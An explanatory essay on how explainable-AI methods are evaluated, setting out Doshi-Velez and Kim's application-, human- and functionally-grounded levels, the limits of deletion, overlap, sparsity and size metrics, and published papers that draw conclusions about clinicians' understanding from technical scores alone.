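# Drawing Conclusions About People from Technical Explanation Metrics, and Declaring the Evaluation's Grounding as a Safeguard

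## Three levels of evidence about explanations

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research on methods that describe why an AI model gave a particular output. A model that classifies medical images may contain millions of learned numbers, and nobody can read the reason for a diagnosis directly from them. XAI methods produce something a person can inspect, such as a coloured map laid over the image or a short list of the measurements that most affected the diagnosis. Researchers can evaluate an explanation by observing what people do with it, or by computing a score without involving people, which is called a technical metric.

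Computing a score takes far less effort than testing an explanation with people, and few researchers go further. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large bibliographic database and found 18,254 XAI papers, but could identify only 128 (0.7%) that tested an explanation with people. Their keyword search would have missed studies whose titles and abstracts did not mention user testing in the expected terms, and an earlier survey they cite, of 300 papers from leading conferences, put the share at one in five.

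Many evaluations that use only technical metrics still draw conclusions about people. In *Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics*, Sebukpor, Odezuligbo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to sort medical images into 26 categories of cancer and healthy tissue. They used Grad-CAM, a common XAI method, to draw heat maps of the image regions that contributed most to each classification, and measured how well those regions matched lesions outlined by pathologists. Their measure, intersection over union, divides the area two regions share by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no overlap. The mean score was 0.08. Two regions of equal size with that score share only about 15% of their area. The team nonetheless described the localisation as "partial but clinically relevant" and wrote that such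 interpretability "enhances clinical trust". Their methods, results and discussion do not describe any test of whether seeing a heat map changed a clinician's trust in the model.

In *Image-Driven Multimodal Deep Learning for Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), Waseem, Iftikhar and colleagues report an overlap of 0.56 on skin lesions and, in the note to their results, equate higher values with "better interpretability". That overlap is evidence that the heat map lies roughly where an expert would draw the lesion, but even a higher score would not show whether a dermatologist who sees the map understands the model any better. We also cannot assume that doctors find heat maps helpful. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, who gave heat maps an average of 2.73 for understandability, against 3.24 for the diagnosis with no explanation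 and 3.67 for a plain box drawn around the finding. The significant difference it reports in understandability is between the box and the heat map, so it does not establish that heat maps are harder to understand than no explanation. The physicians did rate heat maps significantly worse than no explanation on speed, and the researchers conclude that heat maps slow diagnosis down.

### What a model explanation is

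Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application from someone with an income of 30,000, debts of 12,000 and two years in the same job. A feature attribution scores each input's importance to that output: debts −0.5, income −0.2, years in the job +0.1, where a minus sign marks a push towards rejection. A heat map does the same for pixels or image regions. A counterfactual explanation shows a changed input that would have produced a different output. For example, the model would have accepted the application if the debts had been 7,000 and everything else the same. The attribution shows the applicant what influenced the decision, while the counterfactual shows a way to reverse it but not how much the other inputs mattered.

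*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to put a system's workings in terms that a human can understand, so the definition includes a person. A researcher who reports an "interpretability score" is therefore either making a claim about people or using the word in a private technical sense, and readers often cannot tell which.

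Explanations are also hard to evaluate because their definition includes a person. Anyone can check a classifier's accuracy against correct labels, but *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap* (Liao and Xiao, 2023) points out that explainability has no such ground truth. The paper adds that people want explanations for other purposes, such as debugging a model, acting on its output or auditing it for bias. An explanation that helps a developer find errors may be useless to an applicant the model rejected.

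Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote their paper because they thought the field was settling these questions by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed sorting evaluations by whether people take part and how close the task is to real work. This gives three grounding levels, or kinds of evidence an evaluation can rest on.

### Application-grounded evaluation

At this level, the intended users do the real task. If an explanation is meant to help doctors diagnose a particular disease, doctors use it to diagnose that disease. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept a shortened or partial version of the task, provided that domain experts still perform it, since this saves time and makes volunteers easier to find. Researchers measure the outcome of the work, namely whether users catch more errors, discover new facts or discriminate less. As a baseline, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend measuring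 how well explanations written by humans help other people do the same task.

For medicine, *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing and reporting explanation features, takes the strict view that only studies with medical professionals can establish usefulness. It suggests one possible design, in which professionals do the task with and without the explanation to see whether they work better or faster with it.

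An explanation usually comes with a prediction, so the comparison has to separate their effects. A review of medical imaging studies, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons made diagnoses under three conditions. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction plus a saliency map (a heat map of influential pixels). Without the prediction-only condition, the explanation would have appeared to raise accuracy by six percentage points, though nearly all of that gain came from the prediction. The review concludes that the map added no diagnostic accuracy of its own, and reports that 31% of the changes of mind it prompted were wrong.

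*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a more favourable result. Three radiologists read 912 scans, first without heat maps and then with them. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and reading time fell by about a quarter. But the radiologists had already seen each scan when they read it with the heat map, so familiarity may account for part of the gain.

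Such studies cost the most because they take up the time of highly trained people, and even a small design flaw, such as a badly chosen order of readings, can spoil them. But they support the strongest claim, that an explanation helps these users do this work. That claim does not automatically apply to other users or work.

### Human-grounded evaluation

A human-grounded evaluation still tests explanations with real people, but gives them a simpler task that keeps the essence of the intended one. The participants can often be lay people, so researchers can draw on a larger pool and avoid paying specialists. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this level best suits general questions about explanations, such as which kinds people understand best under severe time pressure. They describe three experiments that each measure something different.

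In a binary forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the one they find better. Their preference captures plausibility, which is how reasonable an explanation looks to people. An explanation can look reasonable without reflecting what drove the model's output.

Forward simulation is more demanding, because the participant must predict the model's output from an input and an explanation. In the bank example, a participant would see another applicant's figures with an explanation and say whether the model accepts or rejects the applicant. The test measures understanding of the model, not knowledge of banking, so the correct answer is whatever the model does, even when the model is wrong. A participant who judges creditworthiness perfectly may therefore do badly. Because a coin toss would predict about half of the accept-or-reject decisions correctly, the score means little without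 a comparison group that sees no explanation.

In counterfactual simulation, participants are given an explanation, an input and the model's output, and must work out what would have to change for the model to give a different, specified output. This is a test of people, whereas a counterfactual explanation is a type of explanation that tells them what would have to change. The explanation used in the test may also be of another type, such as a feature attribution.

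Expert participants alone do not make a study application-grounded. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, three haematopathologists rated 150 heat maps, and in 86.7% of the evaluations they reported more trust after reviewing the explanation. They are the intended users, but they rated the heat maps without using them to diagnose patients. Liao and Xiao distinguish between replacing the real task with a proxy task and replacing what users need from an explanation with a proxy metric. This evaluation does both, using rating in place of diagnosing and stated trust in place of a better diagnosis.

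The conclusions a human-grounded study supports also depend on how well it is run. Suh and colleagues found papers that only asked participants to say whether an explanation was explainable, yes or no, or to choose between the new method and an obviously defective alternative. Many other papers recruited students to stand in for pilots, doctors or security experts. A well-run study at this level supports a claim about what people like its participants understand or prefer in a task like the one they did.

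### Functionally-grounded evaluation

Evaluations at this level have no human participants, so they mostly require computing time, with no recruitment or ethics review. The researcher chooses a formal definition of explanation quality, such as the number of features an explanation mentions or its overlap with an expert's outline, and computes it. The result supports a claim about the computed quantity, for example that one method gives shorter explanations than another, or heat maps that overlap more with the outlines. The cancer study is at this level even though pathologists supplied its outlines, because nobody asked them to use the heat maps.

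Doshi-Velez and Kim attach a condition to functionally-grounded evaluation that many who cite their taxonomy overlook. They call this kind of evaluation most appropriate once researchers have already validated the model class or regulariser, for example through human-grounded experiments. (A regulariser is a term in the training objective that penalises some property, such as the use of many features.) If an experiment has shown that people can predict the behaviour of short rule lists better than that of long ones, a researcher who later finds a way to shorten the lists can reasonably report the length alone. Without that experiment, the researcher has no evidence that the shorter lists are easier for people to predict. Doshi-Velez and Kim repeat the condition in both of their examples of functionally-grounded work, noting in parentheses that each assumes someone has run the human experiments.

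They add, more cautiously, that functionally-grounded evaluation "may also be appropriate" when a method is not yet mature, or when experiments on human subjects would be unethical. Both are sensible reasons to leave people out of an evaluation. Testing a method that its inventors are still repairing, for example, would waste participants' time. But neither reason connects the score to people, so a researcher who relies on either still has evidence only about the quantity computed.

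### Matching the claim to the evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim close with a rule: "The claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation." They compare breaking it to citing only accuracy figures in a paper about reliability. Under this rule, researchers who have found a better way to optimise an accepted class of models should use functionally-grounded metrics rather than expensive studies, because their contribution concerns optimisation. Those who make claims about a particular application should test in that application, or at least run a human experiment on a closely related task.

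Overreach is one way to break this rule. It means making a human-centred claim that the grounding level of the evidence does not support. A human-centred claim is about what people understand, trust, prefer or do when given an explanation. Sebukpor and colleagues made a claim about clinicians' trust from functionally-grounded evidence. Overreach is also possible in studies with human participants. The haematopathologists' ratings came from a human-grounded study, and treating them as proof of better diagnoses would have been overreach.

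A claim that goes beyond its evidence may still be true. The lung cancer study also had a functionally-grounded score, a mean overlap of 0.72 between heat maps and radiologists' outlines, and its radiologists did read more accurately with the maps. If the researchers had concluded from the overlap alone that heat maps help radiologists, they would have been guessing, though perhaps correctly.

A paper can keep to the rule simply by choosing the right noun for its result. In *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification*, the researchers removed or inserted the regions that a heat map marked as important in 20 images and recorded how the model's confidence changed. They present the result as evidence of faithfulness, meaning how accurately the explanation reflects what drove the output, and explicitly distinguish it from plausibility. It is debatable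 whether their score measures faithfulness well, and they urge caution about so small a sample, but a computation could support this kind of claim.

Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, describe drawing "human-centered conclusions from purely technical metrics" as a common failure mode. They propose that researchers who introduce a metric declare its grounding level on a standard documentation card, and they say that declaring it explicitly prevents the error.

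## What technical explanation metrics compute

Readers who know that an evaluation is functionally-grounded can tell that no people took part, but not what the researchers computed. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, screened 866 papers in full and found 362 that proposed a technical metric or a variant of one. They sorted these metrics into 41 groups by how they work. Metrics in the largest group, with 119 publications, compare explanations with a known correct answer. Metrics in three other groups alter the model's input in the order of importance that the explanation gives (75 publications), measure the explanation's size (51), or measure how small a change a counterfactual makes (25). These four groups account for nearly half of the review's references, while eight groups have only one publication each. The counts reflect how often researchers proposed a metric,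 not how often they used it, because the review left out papers that only applied an existing one.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced the deletion and insertion scores in *RISE* (2018) as tests of the faithfulness of heat maps. To compute the deletion score, a researcher takes an explanation that ranks an input's features by importance, replaces the top-ranked feature with a supposedly neutral value, such as black for a pixel, and records the model's new output. The researcher then replaces the next feature, and so on until none is left. The score is the area under the curve (AUC) of the output plotted against the share of features replaced. If the explanation ranks the most influential features at the top, the output falls early and the area is small, so a lower score is better.

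Suppose a model estimates the probability that a bank will approve a loan from four facts: whether the applicant owns a home (x₁), has a steady job (x₂), has savings (x₃) and has a guarantor (x₄). Each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the output is

0.1 + 0.4x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.15x₃ + 0.05x₄

The output is 1.0 for an applicant with all four facts. Deleting a fact sets its input to 0. One explanation ranks the facts in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and another ranks them in reverse.

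| Facts deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Order 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.70 |

The trapezoid rule gives the areas by averaging the outputs at the two ends of each step and multiplying by the step's width, here 0.25. For the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the area is 0.25 × (0.8 + 0.45 + 0.225 + 0.125) = 0.40.

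No order can score below 0.40 on this model, and random orders would average 0.55. If the four facts had equal weights with the same total, every order would score 0.55. A score of 0.40 is therefore the best possible on the first model but impossible on the second, so it means little without a comparison. Dembinsky and colleagues found that few metrics of any kind have a clear threshold for a good explanation, and they suggest comparing scores with those of random or naive explanations.

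If the names of the four facts were replaced with codes that nobody can read, the explanation would rank Q7 first, followed by K2, M9 and T4, and an applicant would learn nothing from it. The outputs would still be 1.0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.1, and the area would still be 0.40, because the calculation uses only the model, its inputs and the order of deletion.

Insertion works in the opposite direction. The researcher starts with every feature at its neutral value and restores the features in order of importance, so a larger area is better. In the loan model, the order 1, 2, 3, 4 gives outputs of 0.1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 and 1.0, and an area of 0.70. Both scores also work for models that do more than classify. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) applies them to systems that locate objects in images. The only change is that the curve tracks how similar the model's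 output on the partly hidden image is to the original detection.

Researchers who treat these areas as measures of faithfulness make two assumptions, which *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) spells out. The first is that features contribute independently, which is true of the loan model but not of a deep neural network. The second is that the explanation is meant to show contributions. Some methods instead show sensitivity, or how much the output would change if a feature changed. For an applicant without a home, such a method would rank home ownership first, because acquiring a home would raise the output by 0.4. Deleting that feature changes nothing, since its value is already 0, so the explanation gets a poor deletion score even though it is correct about sensitivity.

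### Overlap with a known region

An overlap score compares the features an explanation marks as important with the region where the researcher believes the evidence lies. Real data rarely show which region determines the output, so researchers often build synthetic data. They may insert a small trigger into some images and train the model to respond to it, or combine several images into a mosaic in which only one tile matters.

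Suppose the region covers 200 pixels and the explanation marks 100, of which 80 lie inside the region. Precision, the share of marked pixels inside the region, is 0.80. Recall, the share of the region that the explanation marks, is 0.40. Intersection over union, the measure used in the cancer study, is 0.36, because the two areas share 80 of the 220 pixels they cover together. The pointing game uses only the pixel with the highest importance, and its score is the share of images in which that pixel falls inside the region.

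These scores can measure faithfulness only if the model relies on the region. Researchers usually infer that it does from the model's high accuracy, but Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that accuracy does not guarantee it. In an extreme demonstration, Wang and Wang altered photographs too slightly for people to notice, choosing the alterations to suit an untrained network. The network classified 99.96% of the altered photographs correctly, against 0.1% of the originals. There is no reason to expect a faithful explanation of that network to highlight the objects in the photographs.

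Wang and Wang also tested the pointing game on a simple linear model that recognises handwritten digits. Each pixel's contribution in such a model is its weight multiplied by its value, so the explanation is exact. The most important pixel always fell inside the box around the digit, a score of 100%. They then changed the weights of the top-left corner pixel so that it contributed most to every class, by the same amount for each. The model gave every image the same label as before, with an accuracy of 79.51%, and the explanation was still exact. The score fell to 0% because the explanation correctly identified the corner pixel, which was outside the box, as the most important.

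Of the 119 publications that compare explanations with a correct answer, 69 take that answer from human annotators. Dembinsky and colleagues treat the scores from these comparisons as measures of plausibility instead of faithfulness.

### Counterfactual sparsity and proximity

Sparsity and proximity both measure how far a counterfactual explanation departs from the original input. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, define them as follows, where x is the original input, x′ is the counterfactual and d is the number of features:

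Sparsity(x, x′) = the number of features i for which xᵢ ≠ xᵢ′

Proximity(x, x′) = |x₁ − x₁′| + |x₂ − x₂′| + … + |x_d − x_d′|

Lower is better for both, provided that the counterfactual is valid, meaning that it really does change the model's output to the desired one.

The rejected applicant from the earlier example had an income of 30,000 and debts of 12,000, and the bank's model would have accepted the application with debts of 7,000. That counterfactual has a sparsity of 1 and a proximity of 5,000. If the model would also accept debts of 9,000 with an income of 31,000, this second counterfactual would have a sparsity of 2 but a proximity of only 4,000. It would be closer to the original even though it changes more features.

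Even that comparison depends on the units. Researchers usually rescale features so that adding, say, money and years makes sense. If debts in the data span 100,000 and incomes span 40,000, dividing each change by its feature's span and adding the results gives a distance of 0.05 for the counterfactual that changes only the debts and 0.055 for the one that changes both features, so the first is now closer. Dembinsky and colleagues list many other distance measures and note that the choice of measure significantly affects the results.

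The formulas also don't measure whether anyone could make the change. A counterfactual that makes the applicant ten years younger has a sparsity of 1 because only one feature changes. Researchers need further metrics to check that a counterfactual doesn't change fixed features such as age, or that it resembles real cases. Liedeker and colleagues, for example, measure resemblance by computing the counterfactual's average distance from the five nearest training examples.

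Many counterfactual methods search directly for an explanation that is a small distance from the original. If their inventors then report that small distance as evidence of quality, they mainly confirm that the search worked. Dembinsky and colleagues raise this concern as an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it. Researchers prefer small changes because they expect people to find them easier to understand and believe, but neither formula measures whether people do.

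### The size of rules and trees

Some explanations are small, readable models, such as lists of rules or decision trees, that imitate the original model. Researchers measure the size of a rule set by counting its rules or the conditions in each rule. For a tree, they count its nodes, its leaves (the end points that give an output) or its depth (the largest number of questions from the top to a leaf). These measures can rank two trees differently. For example, a balanced tree with a depth of 3 can have 8 leaves, while a tree with a depth of 5 can have only 6 if every question splits off a single leaf, so the balanced tree is smaller by depth but larger by number of leaves.

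Researchers also measure the size of other kinds of explanations. They may count the features that score above some threshold in a feature attribution, or the words in a written explanation. Some use the explanation's file size, on the assumption that sparser explanations compress better.

A size score measures only the explanation, so it cannot show whether the explanation describes the model correctly. For example, the single rule "approve everyone" is about as small as a rule set can be, but it is wrong about every applicant the model rejects. To detect such errors, researchers can also measure how often the explanation's predictions match the model's. Even a perfect match would not show that the two work in the same way, because models with different internal reasoning can make the same predictions.

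The argument for small explanations is that people have limited mental capacity and struggle with too much information. Dembinsky and colleagues accept this argument but call conciseness a proxy and say that only evaluation with people can establish actual interpretability.

### How deletion scores can fail on technical terms

Even as a measure of faithfulness, the deletion score has serious weaknesses. Deleting a feature means replacing its value with another, which is rarely neutral. Setting home ownership to 0 in the loan model describes an applicant who does not own a home, rather than one whose home ownership is unknown. Researchers often use the average value in the data instead. Suppose 90% of applicants own a home and half have each of the other advantages. Replacing home ownership with its average of 0.9 lowers the output by only 0.04, while replacing the steady job with 0.5 lowers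 it by 0.15. The order 1, 2, 3, 4, which was the best possible with zeros, scores 0.84. An explanation that ranks the job first, savings second and home ownership third gets a better score of 0.80, although the model and the applicant are the same in both tests. Wang and Wang observe that no theory justifies treating any replacement value as truly uninformative.

Deletion also produces inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. When thousands of pixels in a photograph are blacked out, the model's confidence may collapse because the image looks strange, rather than because it contains less information. Wang and Wang tested this on an image classifier. At the start of the process, deleting pixels at random lowered the classifier's output faster than deleting them in the order given by Grad-CAM, the heat-map method used in the cancer study. By this metric, a random order would be the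 better explanation. The pixels that Grad-CAM marks form a solid patch, whereas random deletion scatters isolated dots across the image. When Wang and Wang scattered the dots only within the area Grad-CAM had marked, the output fell faster than with either random deletion or Grad-CAM's own order. They conclude that the output falls both because the deleted pixels carry information and because they are isolated, and the score does not separate the two effects.

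Gipiškis and Kurasova, who filled out their documentation card for the deletion score as an example, warn that a method could game the score by choosing features whose removal creates severe artefacts. The direction of the metric is easy to confuse, even in a document meant to standardise reporting. They describe the result as a "high" score, although lower scores are better on the scale used in *RISE*.

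One remedy is to remove the features from the training data too and retrain the model, so that the altered inputs resemble the data it was trained on. But researchers are then testing a new model, which may have learned to use other features. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that such tests measure how informative a method's selected features are on average, not whether a particular explanation of the original model was right.

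Correlated features cause a different problem. Suppose the loan model also receives the applicant's mortgage record, and treats either that record or a declaration of home ownership as proof that the applicant owns a home. An explanation may correctly rank the declaration first, but deleting it does not change the model's output because the mortgage record is still there. The area therefore stays large, and the explanation looks poor.

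Tracking accuracy instead of the model's output, as *TimeREISE* (2022) does for time series, can add a further error. Wang and Wang show that this can mislead even when the model is linear. Suppose an image scores 0.8 for "cat" and 0.6 for "dog", that fur adds 0.5 to both scores, and that whiskers add 0.3 to "cat" alone. Fur contributes more to the cat score than whiskers do, but deleting it lowers "cat" to 0.3 and "dog" to 0.1, so the label is still "cat". Deleting the whiskers lowers "cat" to 0.5 and leaves "dog" at 0.6, so the label changes to "dog". A correct explanation that ranks fur first would therefore seem worse than one that ranks whiskers first.

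### When faithfulness metrics disagree

In the loan model, deletion and insertion always rank explanations the same way. With zeros as the replacement value, the two areas add up to 1.10 for every order, so an order that lowers one raises the other by the same amount. The rankings also match for any other model that adds up separate contributions. In a neural network, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so the two scores can rank explanations differently.

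*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria et al., 2021) reports insertion and deletion scores for several heat-map methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. XRAI did better than DeepLIFT on insertion (0.40 to 0.28, where higher is better) but worse on deletion (0.086 to 0.014, where lower is better). A researcher who reported only one score could have declared either method more faithful, depending on which score they chose.

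*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) attributes such reversals partly to the shape of the heat map. Insertion starts from a black image, so a map that spreads importance widely scores well by restoring useful secondary detail early, while sharper maps do better on deletion. The paper favours deletion because the first steps of deletion stay close to the real image. *TimeREISE* also found opposite results on the two scores, but its noisy, spiky maps did better on insertion, so the shape of a map may not reliably predict its scores outside images.

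Some disagreement between metrics is legitimate because they test different properties. Deletion tests whether the top-ranked features are necessary for the output, and insertion tests whether they are sufficient for it. Gipiškis and Kurasova advise prioritizing deletion when the purpose is to find features the model cannot work without, as in a safety audit. Researchers obscure this difference when they report either score simply as "faithfulness".

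The best-known comparison is the 2023 M4 benchmark, which tested faithfulness metrics for feature attributions on several types of data and model. According to Liedeker and colleagues, it found that widely used metrics correlated only weakly with one another and could give contradictory rankings of the same methods. Later work has not settled which metric to trust. Baer and colleagues, reviewing the evidence in 2026, report that deletion-type scores depend on how researchers alter the features and on which class the model predicts. They also report that deletion-type and overlap scores can disagree about the same explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues, who did not compare metrics themselves, list when metrics agree as a question for future research.

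### Why a better metric would not prevent overreach

All these failures concern whether a score measures the technical property it is supposed to. Researchers could in principle repair them with a better replacement value or a test that handles correlated features, but overreach would still be possible. The loan model shows this. Its contributions are independent, the order 1, 2, 3, 4 matches their true sizes, and its deletion score with zeros is the best possible. That score stays the same when the applicant receives a list of meaningless codes.

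Leaving people out of these scores is a strength for their original purpose. Petsiuk and colleagues argued in *RISE* that a metric that depends on human judgement cannot establish whether an explanation reflects the model's actual decision process. That argument is sound for faithfulness, but it does not justify reading the scores as evidence of human understanding.

Baer and colleagues divide the usual promise of feature attributions into two claims. The first is that the explanation accurately reflects the model, and the second is that this accuracy improves human understanding. They describe a large literature on the first claim and call the second largely untested. Better deletion or overlap scores can support only the first claim.

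The names of metrics can hide this gap. Dembinsky and colleagues sort technical metrics by seven desirable properties and group two of these properties, conciseness and agreement with human expectations, under interpretability. A researcher can compute metrics for both without showing anyone an explanation.

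## How a score becomes a claim about people

Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* that researchers move from a technical metric to a claim about people by assuming that explanations with higher scores will benefit users more. They were writing about systems that answer questions and cite supporting sentences, but the assumption is just as common with heat maps and counterfactuals. It combines four inferences, each of which needs a premise that the score does not provide. The first is that the score shows the explanation has some property, such as faithfulness. The second is that this property makes a person who sees the explanation understand the model. The third is that this understanding improves the person's performance at a task, and the fourth is that the improvement carries over from the test to real use.

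### The four links and their missing premises

A bank might show feature attributions to its loan officers so that they can catch applicants whom the model wrongly rejects. The developer's evidence might be a good deletion score.

The link from score to property holds only if the deletion score measures faithfulness for this model and these data. Gipiškis and Kurasova distinguish properties, which are conceptual, from the metrics that quantify them, and note that the mapping between the two is neither unique nor exact. The problems with replacement values and correlated features, and the disagreements between metrics, all arise at this link. It is the only one of the four links that researchers can examine without involving people.

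An explanation's technical properties lead to understanding only if people can read the explanation and interpret it correctly. Schuff and colleagues give the trivial example of a perfect explanation in Spanish, which is useless to someone who speaks only English. They also draw on an older account of explanation as conversation, in which one person works out the causes of an event and then communicates them to another. An XAI method can find the causes but fail to communicate them. A loan officer who sees "debts −0.5" might wrongly conclude that debts made up half of the decision.

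Understanding an explanation improves a person's performance only if it gives them the knowledge the task requires. An officer may understand that debts weighed most heavily and still be unable to tell that a clerk entered the debts incorrectly. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) describes a heat map that correctly marks a lesion in a mammogram. If the radiologist had already found the lesion, the map does not help her decide what it is or what to do about it.

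The last link, from performance in a test to benefit in real use, depends on how closely the test resembles the work. In an experiment, officers might judge 20 applications and be told to study every explanation. At the bank, they might have 200 applications and stop looking at the explanations by the second week. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, report that evaluations with real users on real tasks can give very different results from simplified ones. Explanations may also be hard to fit into existing workflows, a problem reported by 13 of the 34 researchers and practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed.

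Good evidence for each link separately would still not guarantee the whole chain. Suppose that, across many XAI methods, faithfulness scores have a correlation of 0.7 with people's understanding, and understanding has a correlation of 0.7 with task performance. Both are strong. Yet the lowest correlation between scores and performance that is mathematically compatible with them is

0.7 × 0.7 − √(1 − 0.7²) × √(1 − 0.7²) = 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02

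If faithfulness improved one part of people's understanding but their performance depended on another, the methods with the best faithfulness scores could be no better for performance than the others.

A claim that people understand the model needs only the first two of the four links, and a claim of faithfulness needs only the first. The chain matters when the score is the only evidence, but researchers can also test directly whether people benefit. If loan officers catch more errors with the explanation than without it, that is evidence of a benefit whatever the deletion score was.

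### How wording hides the links

Few researchers state and defend these premises. More often, they use a word with two meanings, and the reader takes a claim about the score as a claim about people. *FCx* (2026) presents a method for generating counterfactuals that changes as few features as possible, to make the explanation "more interpretable for the end-user". That phrase describes a user's state of mind, but the formula that follows only counts the changed features. Reading the two together, one can mistake a lower count for a more interpretable explanation. *GradCFA* (2026) similarly defines feasibility as how easily a user could carry out a suggested change, then encourages it by favouring small changes to few features.

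Calling a model "explainable by design" also doesn't show that people can understand it. Suh and colleagues list the phrase among the reasons they observed for leaving people out of evaluations, and Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, found papers that skipped quantitative evaluation because their model was "inherently interpretable". When a short list of rules makes the decisions, the list is itself the explanation, so nobody has to ask whether the explanation is faithful. Sokol and Vogt accept this, but they still want such models tested with people in the setting where they will be used. They cite studies in which people found the formulation of linear models confusing and took the first question in a decision tree to be about the most important feature. Size also affects understanding, since a loan model with 400 weights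 is as transparent as one with four, but almost nobody could follow it. Designers can't safely judge from their own experience either, because Suh and colleagues point to evidence that experts who help to craft a method can be vastly overconfident about how well they understand it.

A verb can make what a tool is meant to do sound like something it has been shown to do. *Interpretable Deep Learning Models for Breast Cancer Diagnosis Using Medical Imaging* (2026) introduces its explanations by describing the lack of trust and transparency as an obstacle to clinical adoption, and then states that the tools "aid doctors in verifying" the regions that mattered most. Researchers do build heat maps to aid doctors, but "aid" also implies that the maps succeed, and whether doctors verify anything better with them is an empirical question. "Allow", "enable" and "help" often have the same effect. The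 effect is strongest when a paper opens with users and their needs, evaluates with formulas, and returns to the users in its conclusion, because a reader can easily get the impression that users took part in the evaluation.

Some papers rely on a handful of pictures instead of a score. Nauta and colleagues call this anecdotal evidence. The authors show a few examples, which they may have chosen because they look good, and invite the reader to agree that the highlighted regions make sense. Such agreement is weak evidence even of faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues cite a finding by Adebayo and others that heat maps can closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using the model. Someone who sees the outline of a bird highlighted may take it for the model's reason for answering "bird". A strange-looking heat map is equally ambiguous, because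 either the model or the explanation method could be at fault.

### Four published claims

Bechtoldt and Bender (2026), in *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable*, propose a method that generates counterfactuals for graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms joined by bonds. They conclude from a benchmark on four datasets that it is "the only method that jointly produces faithful and understandable counterfactuals". They define understandability as whether the intended recipient, "usually a human", can understand the explanation. They then measure it by sparsity, which they calculate separately for bonds, atom types and bond types. For bonds, the formula is

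Edge sparsity = 1 − (bonds added or removed) / (bonds in the original molecule)

with 0 as the lowest possible value. If a counterfactual removes one bond from a molecule with 20 and adds another, its edge sparsity is 1 − 2/20 = 0.90. That is the score whether the reader is a toxicologist or someone who has never seen a structural formula.

This argument assumes that sparser edits are easier for the intended reader to understand. Bechtoldt and Bender reason that people can take in a concise explanation quickly, whereas a rewrite of the whole graph would overwhelm them. Few people would dispute that a complete rewrite is overwhelming, but this does not establish that an explanation scoring 0.95 is easier to understand than one scoring 0.90, and conciseness might be necessary for understanding without being sufficient. Bechtoldt and Bender adapt their criteria from earlier work on images, and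 *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) defines understandability in almost the same words. In that paper, sparseness can characterise understandability when the changes take place in an "interpretable latent space", meaning an internal representation whose dimensions people can make sense of. The version for graphs relies instead on the counterfactual being a graph that people can inspect, which Bechtoldt and Bender say guarantees "an intrinsic level of understandability".

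A separate question is whether Bechtoldt and Bender's faithfulness score measures faithfulness. They train a second model to imitate the first, then take the counterfactuals that change the first model's output and calculate the share that also change the second's. If 100 counterfactuals change the first model's output and 80 of those also change the second's, the score is 0.80. The other 20 may exploit quirks of the first model, and Bechtoldt and Bender have good reason to regard such quirks as unrepresentative of its wider behaviour. However, a counterfactual that exploits a quirk is still true of the model that has the quirk. "Robust and sparse" would have described what they measured without making a claim about readers.

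Isa, Boukari and Aliyu (2026), in *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, infer clinical importance from sparsity and proximity. They generated counterfactuals for 60 patients, and every one changed the model's output. On average the counterfactuals altered 2.37 features, fewer than those of any other method that reliably changed the output. The abstract calls this a "clinically important" outcome. The introduction explains at length what clinicians demand of an explanation, but none of the four contributions it lists involves testing one with clinicians. The argument does not address whether a doctor would understand these counterfactuals or make better decisions with them.

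There are reasons to doubt that a doctor would. Each patient's record combines 30 clinical measurements with 150 numbers derived from microscope images. A neural network reduced each piece of an image to 2,048 numbers, and a statistical procedure condensed these to 150, none of which corresponds to anything a pathologist has a name for. The model uses 62 features. If those come from the 180 in the record, at least 32 are image numbers, and a counterfactual could slightly increase the 87th image number and slightly decrease the 112th. Its sparsity would be 2, the same as if it had changed the tumour's size and grade.

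Isa and colleagues want to help clinicians who ask what would change a malignant diagnosis to a benign one, but the 60 counterfactuals show what would move a patient from "benign" to "malignant". The data come from patients with invasive breast cancer, and these labels separate lower-risk from higher-risk cases. The perfect success rate is also partly a result of the design, because when the search fails, the method copies features from a real patient in the other group until the output changes.

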